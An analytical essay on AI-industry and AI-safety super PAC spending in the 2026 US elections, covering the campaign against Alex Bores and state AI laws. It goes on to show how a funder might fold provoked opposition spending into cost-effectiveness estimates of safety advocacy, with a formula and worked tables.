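Two lawmakers who helped write prominent state AI laws also won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law on automated decisions, made his record on state AI laws central to his campaign. Wiener brings at least as much experience with frontier-safety legislation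 to Congress as Bores would have.

Some candidates who won with the AI industry's support disagree with their donors about regulation. The Leading the Future network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the candidates the network supported most, wants "federal guardrails" and says AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of support, is closer to the network's position and stresses preserving American innovation in federal legislation.

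A tally of wins and losses can miss whether the winners support AI safety policy. Citation Needed's tracker has a column headed "Goal achieved?", which usually records whether a supported candidate won or an opposed one lost. McAdams's victory and Bores's defeat would both count as goals achieved, although McAdams wants guardrails and a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act took the seat Bores wanted.

### Why win rates say little

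A group that backs favourites will have a high win rate even if its spending has no effect. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. Those odds alone give it about 43 expected wins out of 48 (38.8 plus 4). The probabilities are invented, but they are realistic for a list made up mostly of safe seats, and the result roughly matches Leading the Future's actual record.

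Real data point the same way. Citation Needed lists 20 federal candidates who received direct donations from AI companies and executives but no AI super PAC spending, along with the late-October rating of each race by the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster. Fourteen of the 20 reached the general election and had a result. All 11 candidates favoured by the ratings won, and the other three, two underdogs and one candidate in a toss-up, lost. The ratings are enough to explain every result without the donations. In North Carolina's Senate race, donors gave $99,500 to Roy Cooper and $37,000 to his opponent, Michael Whatley, so they would have backed the winner either way.

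Primaries are a better place to look for influence, because in a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on them, according to UA.News, because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. By the summer, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. Only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had won every race except Bores's.

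These records, like the November ones, are hard to interpret because AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who rarely lose, as the trade-group head Adam Kovacevich points out in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Close races are more informative. Public First spent $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night. The money likely helped her, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Foushee co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI, so this may be the clearest case in which AI money affected who will write AI rules in Congress, and the money came from the pro-regulation side.

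### Why spending fell before the general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and only $8.5 million on the general election up to late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending went to contested general-election races. A loss of interest in fighting is one of several possible explanations, which differ for the two networks.

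Public First may have run low on money, since its super PACs had less than $2 million left at the end of September. Leading the Future's committees had about $34 million in mid-October and, by Stan's account, just over $20 million at the end of the cycle, so they chose to hold money back, perhaps partly because they had always planned to concentrate on primaries. The network also says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

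Sledge and the people he interviewed think public anger was the main cause. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise the data centre buildout. In June, Rogelberg cited a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues. By November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, and two-thirds said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. These polls asked different questions, so they don't show how much opinion changed, but they suggest that AI had become a much riskier issue for candidates with AI backers.

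If an AI super PAC's support loses a candidate votes, its donors have reason to spend less, however much they dislike a safety bill. Campaign spending can therefore be low even when opposition is strong, and that opposition may move to lobbying or to groups that don't name their donors. Reported lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose by almost a third between the second and third quarters of 2026, but this doesn't prove that opposition moved there from campaign spending, because some of the increase was Anthropic's and much of the rest had commercial purposes.

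Public opinion can also distort the correlation between spending and defeats. Voters' anger at AI companies can make safety bills easier to pass and campaign spending less useful. Spending and defeats would then fall together, and it could look as if less money had caused fewer defeats when voters had caused both. Companies also tend to spend most where a bill looks likely to pass, which has the opposite effect and makes spending look less effective than it is. There's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

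### Laws, and the 41 senators

Laws are a more direct test than elections, and in the states the pattern is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if spending measured backlash. AI companies and investors spent large sums in California and New York, and both states passed frontier-safety laws, though weaker ones than their sponsors wanted. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill died after a White House letter, which doesn't appear in spending figures. Fiefia has since won his race for the state Senate and says he will keep working on AI, according to Axios.

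Illinois, one of the four states that Leading the Future chose at its launch, enacted an AI bill, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), AI and cryptocurrency committees had put millions of dollars into the state's Democratic primaries that March and often lost. Most of the traceable money went into races for Congress, however, so SB 315 is a weak test of whether money influences state legislators. Meta's Illinois committee, which does work on state races, had spent less than $700,000 by June. The industry's presence in the state didn't prevent a law, but the bill might have been stricter without it.

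In Congress, the industry needs far less success than the advocates do. After the election, Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can block one. A president who dislikes the bill can also veto it. By this reasoning, the network could lose many of its races and still get what it wants if it has enough allies left in the Senate. Its choice of races partly fits this. In September it announced a $2 million campaign for Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, all states where a Republican would normally expect to win.

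But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which usually takes 60 votes too. When the Senate voted on the moratorium in 2025, only one senator supported keeping it. Forty-one senators can stop a federal safety law, but they can't remove California's or New York's, and other states can add their own while there is no federal law. Rogelberg similarly writes that a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future while a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First. The 41-senator argument therefore explains why poor election results needn't worry the industry about federal rules, but it applies much less to the states, where safety advocates have been winning.

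The 41 senators also don't have to owe the network anything. Many may oppose new regulation on principle, or because the president does. Federal bills could keep failing even if super PAC spending fell to zero, and the indicator would then show no opposition.

### Deterrence

Donors may have wanted most to deter lawmakers from pursuing AI safety policy. Deterrence leaves almost no record, unlike a defeat, which may leave a roll call, a veto letter or a concession speech. The evidence would be a bill that nobody introduced or an audit requirement that a sponsor dropped before the first draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future sought to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Kovacevich, whose own group opposed SB 53, also thinks the super PACs' strategies are partly meant to send a signal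 to other politicians.

The model for AI super PAC spending is the 2024 campaign in which Fairshake spent more than $40 million to unseat Sherrod Brown. Transformer writes that many people credit Fairshake with the most pro-crypto Congress ever. If they are right, spending on one Ohio race changed the behaviour of legislators who never faced an advertisement. Leading the Future chose to make an example of Bores, the only candidate it had opposed by the June primary.

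This example doesn't seem to have frightened many people. Lasher didn't back away from the RAISE Act, and two of its supporters in Albany introduced a stricter successor four months after Bores lost. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. Brown himself returned to the Senate in November, partly by appealing to voters' unease about data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be much more frightened of voters than of pro-AI spending.

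But all of these examples come from politicians who spoke up. If a state representative had planned an incident-reporting bill but chose another subject after seeing what happened in Manhattan, no list of races or bills would include them. Counting the politicians who defied the industry can show that deterrence was incomplete, but not how many others stayed quiet.

When state legislatures meet in 2027, researchers could look for signs that spending has deterred safety bills. They could count the new bills in states where Meta or Leading the Future has a committee and in similar states where neither does, and compare first drafts with the same sponsors' earlier bills. Private interviews with legislators and their staff might help more, since they could explain which bills they had considered and why they had dropped them. Even then, public anger could raise the number of bills everywhere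 and hide a real deterrent effect, and the super PACs would have chosen states where they already expected trouble.

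## How should the figures enter a cost-effectiveness estimate?

Few published cost-effectiveness estimates of AI policy advocacy subtract anything for the opposition it provokes, and the large funders don't appear to publish such estimates at all. The clearest exception is *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025), published the day Bores announced his run for Congress. It estimates how much a donation would raise his chance of winning, then cuts that estimate by 10 percent because the money might also draw in the industry's super PAC.

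### How Neyman set the discount

Neyman estimated how the super PAC would respond if Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day. He guessed that it had an 80 percent chance of entering the race even if Bores raised very little, and that in this case the extra million would lead it to spend about $300,000 more. He also guessed that the million would add 5 percentage points to the chance that it entered at all. If the million did cause it to enter, he assumed it would spend about $2 million, a figure he took from Fairshake's record in the 2024 congressional races.

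He counted each super PAC dollar as worth a quarter of a dollar donated early to a candidate. Super PACs can't coordinate with campaigns, and their spending doesn't help a candidate win endorsements the way strong early fundraising does.

| Case | Chance | Opposition spending caused | Expected amount | Loss per $1 million donated, at a quarter of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC enters anyway | 80% | $300,000 | $240,000 | 6% |
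| Donation brings it in | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | 2.5% |
| Total | | | $340,000 | 8.5% |

Neyman then weighed two effects he didn't calculate. The super PAC can't spend the money it uses against Bores elsewhere, which makes 8.5 percent slightly too high. But if Bores lost, other politicians might learn to fear the super PAC, which makes the figure too low. He settled on about 10 percent, which raised the estimated cost of adding one percentage point to Bores's chances from about $75,000 to $85,000. The estimate therefore includes only a small adjustment for deterrence, which may have been the main purpose of the industry's spending.

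The super PAC spent much more than he expected. Think Big spent over $8 million against Bores, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Replacing the $2 million in the table with $8 million raises the total discount to 16 percent, and also multiplying the $300,000 by four raises it to 34 percent. Neither figure is a proper correction, because some of the $8 million may have been a response to Public First's later spending rather than to launch-day donations.

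Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the model with ranges in place of single numbers. He called the opposition discount "completely made up" and thought 10 percent was too low, but centred his range there because he had no evidence for a better number. The discount was one of the three most influential of the model's seven inputs, and the cost of winning a vote was the most influential.

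Dickens hesitated to apply a larger discount partly because he believed that super PACs can't directly advertise for or against particular candidates. They can, and Think Big did, so his argument supports a larger discount than he thought. His decision to value direct gifts more highly than super PAC money is better supported. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* also argues that direct gifts help campaigns in a way super PAC money can't.

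Two days after the Bores post, Neyman published a similar estimate for Scott Wiener, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*. It has no separate opposition term, but it values a Wiener donation relative to a Bores donation, so the 10 percent carried over without any judgement about whether it suited a San Francisco race. Neyman also noted that some people think SB 1047 did net harm by provoking the technology industry to oppose safety laws, while others think its ideas survived in efforts like the RAISE Act. He leaned towards the more favourable view, with little confidence, and did not quantify either effect.

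### The formula

Our funder can write the opposition term separately:

net value = pV − λsT

Here p is the increase in the chance of a policy win due to the programme, and V is the dollar value of that win. T is measured opposition spending, s is the share of it that the advocacy provoked, and λ is the value lost per dollar of that share. If a programme adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a law worth $2 billion, pV is $100 million. The funder would compare the net value with the programme's cost, which the formula leaves out.

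She can learn something about T from spending data, though the figure depends on whom she counts and when. UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026) gives late-October 2026 figures of about $36 million spent and $125 million raised by groups that favour looser AI rules. After the election, Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future alone had spent at least $54 million.

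The same data put only weak limits on s. The evidence on cause suggests that commercial interests explain much of the spending and that safety bills influenced the choice of some targets, so s could have almost any intermediate value. People who know Congress also disagree with one another. One participant in the discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on AI governance, thinks Republican opposition comes mostly from general hostility to regulation and a wish to reject everything the Biden administration did. If so, s is small, and advocates could keep it small by insisting on sponsors from both parties. The White House's letter opposing a Republican's safety bill in Utah casts doubt on how well that would work.

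Spending data say nothing about λ. A filing shows what a donor paid, but not which bill a legislator then decided not to introduce. Informed guesses differ widely:

- Neyman's adjustment makes an opposing dollar worth a quarter of an early donation.
- Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that opponents can undo a focused political effort with a fraction of its funds, which would make an opposing dollar worth more than a supporting one.
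- *Consider supporting Alex Bores* describes Leading the Future's campaign as an attempt to destroy one safety-conscious politician so that the rest take fright. If that worked, most of the damage would fall outside the race, and a few million dollars might do nearly all of it.

λ could also be negative. The attacks on Bores gave him national attention, mobilised safety advocates and ended up costing the super PAC a $25 million gift.

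λ is also unlikely to be constant. At Neyman's rates, before the opposition discount, $75,000 in early donations adds a percentage point to Bores's chances, so removing one should take about $300,000 of super PAC money. The $8 million would then have cut his chances by about 27 points, but Neyman gave him only an initial 20 percent chance. The first dollars must have more effect than the last ones, so the λ in the formula has to be an average over all the provoked spending.

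Some of the harm may not pass through T. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand on AI, and that some candidates refuse to engage with the subject. He attributes this to AI money from both sides, which makes every race it enters about AI. If he is right, the advocates' own spending causes part of the harm, and the formula would leave that part out even if it counted the opposition's spending perfectly.

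### A worked example

Suppose a programme has a pV of $100 million, an invented figure, and the funder sets T at the $54 million that Leading the Future reportedly spent. For a low estimate of s, she counts only the $8 million spent against Bores, the case where a safety law most clearly prompted the spending, so s is about 0.15. For a high estimate, she counts all $54 million, so s is 1.

She doesn't know λ, but she can calculate the value at which the programme stops being worthwhile, pV/(sT). This is 12.5 at the low estimate and about 1.9 at the high one. The table shows net value in millions of dollars for several values of λ.

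| | s = 0.15 ($8 million) | s = 0.5 ($27 million) | s = 1 ($54 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 92 | 73 | 46 |
| λ = 2 | 84 | 46 | −8 |
| λ = 5 | 60 | −35 | −170 |
| λ = 15 | −20 | −305 | −710 |
| Break-even λ | 12.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

If λ is 1, the programme is worth funding whatever the attributable share, s. If λ is 15, it does net harm even on the low estimate of s. If λ is between 1.9 and 12.5, whether the programme is worth funding depends on s.

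Value lost per dollar, λ, is hard to judge intuitively, but the funder can restate it as a drop in the next safety law's chance of passing. If that law would also be worth $2 billion, the programme breaks even when the provoked opposition lowers the law's chance by 5 percentage points, as much as the programme raised the first law's chance. This holds whether the provoked opposition was $8 million or $54 million. So if she could learn directly how much the backlash had hurt the next law's chance, for instance by interviewing legislators and their staff, she would not need T, s or λ.

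Neither estimate of s is a strict limit. The true share could be below 0.15, because Leading the Future already had the money and might have spent some of the $8 million on another race if Bores had stayed out. Adding the industry's other attack advertising would hardly change the low estimate. Up to 22 June 2026, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counted $8.6 million spent against Democrats and $98,000 against a Republican, out of $47.1 million in independent expenditures by all sides. But ads that praise a candidate can also be a way to oppose a rival who wants stricter rules, and a low estimate based on attacks leaves those ads out.

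Provoked spending could exceed $54 million, because T covers only one network. Meta had set aside another $65 million for its own committees. Including that money would raise T to $119 million and lower the break-even λ, with s at 1, to about 0.8. But doing so would count unspent money the same as spent money and treat Meta's whole political budget as a response to safety advocates.

### One programme among many

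So far the example attributes to a single programme the opposition that the whole safety movement provoked. If the programme instead accounts for a tenth of all spending on safety advocacy, and is responsible for a tenth of the opposition, its share falls to between $0.8 million and $5.4 million. The break-even λ then rises to 125 at the low figure and about 18.5 at the high one, and almost no plausible backlash would make the programme a mistake.

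That result holds only if the programme still produces $100 million of value by itself. If the whole movement produces $100 million, a tenth of it produces $10 million, and the break-even λ is again between 12.5 and 1.9. Dividing the blame therefore favours only programmes that produce more than their share of the benefits.

Attributing opposition to each programme in proportion to its size uses the average response, which is total provoked opposition divided by total advocacy. A funder deciding whether to make one more grant needs the marginal response, the extra opposition that this grant would provoke. The two can differ widely. On Neyman's estimate, the extra million in donations caused $340,000 of the super PAC's expected spending. If the super PAC would also have spent $2 million in the cases where it was getting involved anyway, its total expected spending was about $1.9 million. Attributing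 all of that to the donations would overstate their effect more than fivefold.

The marginal response can be smaller or larger than the average. Suppose $100 million of advocacy has provoked $20 million in opposition spending, an average of 20 cents per dollar. If the opponents' main decision was whether to set up a super PAC, and they have already done so, another $1 million for research on incident reporting may provoke no further spending. But $1 million for the campaign of the legislator they fear most could provoke several million dollars in opposition spending.

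Leicht expects this kind of escalation wherever safety money is concentrated. He argues that when a few similar organisations spend visibly on the same races, opponents can easily identify them, raise money against them and enter the same districts. He recommends funding many separate groups with different politics, so that none is an easy target. If he is right, the marginal response depends at least as much on where a grant goes as on its size, which an average will not show.

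### Four errors

Subtracting opposition that p already reflects counts it twice. Suppose a campaign would raise a bill's chances by 8 points with no resistance and by 5 points with the usual resistance. If V is $2 billion, a funder who uses 5 points gets a pV of $100 million, which already leaves out the $60 million lost to resistance. Subtracting that $60 million again as backlash would wrongly give $40 million. The same mistake is possible with Neyman's figure of $85,000 a point, which already includes his discount. Anyone who uses that figure and also accounts for the $8 million spent against Bores should count only the harm outside the race, such as the effect on other candidates.

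Totals for the AI industry also combine money from companies that oppose a rule with money from companies that support it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. Its list of donors includes Anthropic as well as Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Including them all is reasonable in a study of corporate money in elections, but a funder who used the total as T would count Anthropic's $40 million for stricter rules as opposition to them. At s = 1, the break-even λ would then be 0.56, compared with 0.71 without Anthropic's money.

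Lobbying totals have the same problem. The three AI companies spent $14 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.4 million without Anthropic.

Counting transfers between committees can double T, as Libnanews warns. Adding up what each committee in Leading the Future's network had paid out by mid-October gives about $90 million, but only about $43 million had gone to outsiders. The double counting would lower the break-even λ at s = 1 from about 2.3 to 1.1, which could make a grant that looks worthwhile no longer look so.

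The fourth error is to treat the ratio of the two sides' spending as the opposition provoked by each dollar of safety advocacy. Leading the Future's $54 million divided by Public First's $63 million is 0.86, but Public First began as a reply to Leading the Future, so part of the $63 million is a response to the industry's money and can't have caused it.

The ratio also leaves out the advocacy that could have provoked the industry. Whatever alarmed Leading the Future's donors in the summer of 2025 happened before Public First existed, so the $63 million includes none of the money spent on it. The right denominator for the donors' decision to fund Leading the Future would be what advocates had spent on campaigns for safety laws up to August 2025. A funder considering a grant to Public First today needs to know how much more the industry would spend in response, and the ratio doesn't show that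 either.

### How to report the indicator

Reporting a single total makes all of these errors more likely. A better report would put the most informative evidence first and show supporters of safety rules separately from opponents. The examples below use figures already discussed.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| New entrants: organisations that lobbied or spent on elections for the first time, with their positions on safety bills | OpenAI, which first lobbied in California in 2024 and opposed SB 1047 that year |
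| Bill-specific filings: contracts, advertisements and lobbying entries that name a safety bill, with the filer's position | The American Innovators Network's $250,000 or more in New York contracts while it fought the RAISE Act, though the contracts probably covered other bills too |
| Provoked opposition, as a range | $8 million to $54 million for Leading the Future |
| Spending relative to company revenue | Nvidia's lobbying, which rose from about 0.0005 percent of revenue to 0.0013 percent, probably because of chip exports |
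| Break-even λ for the programme under review | 12.5 to 1.9 at a pV of $100 million |

New entrants and bill-specific filings come first because a company may react to a bill with little change in its total lobbying spending, as the study of visa lobbying suggested. Both can still be misleading, since a new entrant may support the bill and lobbyists can describe their work too broadly to mention the bill.

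Measuring spending relative to revenue helps separate a reaction to safety policy from ordinary growth, but it doesn't work for Leading the Future because its main donors gave their own money. The funder could instead compare super PACs with other industries' committees, such as Fairshake with its $166 million.

Each figure needs a date, a list of the organisations it covers and a label for money raised, money spent or cash on hand. The funder should choose the list before she sees the figures, because otherwise she can get almost any total she wants. With s fixed at 1, UA.News' figures give a break-even λ of 2.8 if T is the $36 million spent and 0.8 if T is the $125 million raised. Part of that gap probably comes from transfers counted more than once, since the receipts of Leading the Future's committees add up to close to $125 million.

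The analyst should also report the break-even λ instead of a net value. To calculate a net value, she would have to choose a λ, and readers might think the result came directly from the filings. With a break-even figure, a sceptic who thinks opposition money does great damage and an advocate who thinks it does little can use the same report and see where they differ.

### Is a range this wide any use?

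A critic could say that this exercise achieves no more than recording the backlash as unknown. The high estimate of provoked opposition is almost seven times the low one, λ is a guess, and changing either can change the sign of the answer.

The range is no wider than others that people already use. Dickens's middle 50 percent range for the cost of adding one point to Bores's chances ran from $36,000 to $380,000, a factor of 11, and he still found the model worth improving. His full range would be wider, whereas 0.15 and 1 are already close to the extremes for s. His sensitivity analysis showed that the cost of a vote was the first thing to look into. In the example, the same method would put λ first, because no filing limits its value.

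A wide range can also rule out claims. If someone says that the backlash cancelled out a $100 million programme and that each opposing dollar destroyed a dollar of value, they are claiming that the programme provoked $100 million of opposition. That is almost twice what Leading the Future reportedly spent for all purposes. They would have to point to other money, such as Meta's reserve or donations that nonprofits don't disclose, or argue for a higher λ. Either would be a specific claim that others can examine. An advocate who says the backlash was trivial also has to explain the $8 million spent against the RAISE Act's sponsor, perhaps by arguing that it did little harm to later bills.

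The range also matters less when the programme's benefits are larger. At a pV of $1 billion, the break-even λ runs from 125 down to 18.5, so the funder can probably go ahead without settling the attributable share. At $10 million, it runs from 1.25 down to about 0.2, so even a modest backlash could outweigh the benefits. In that case, she would do better to ask legislators which bills they had been afraid to introduce than to refine the spending total.
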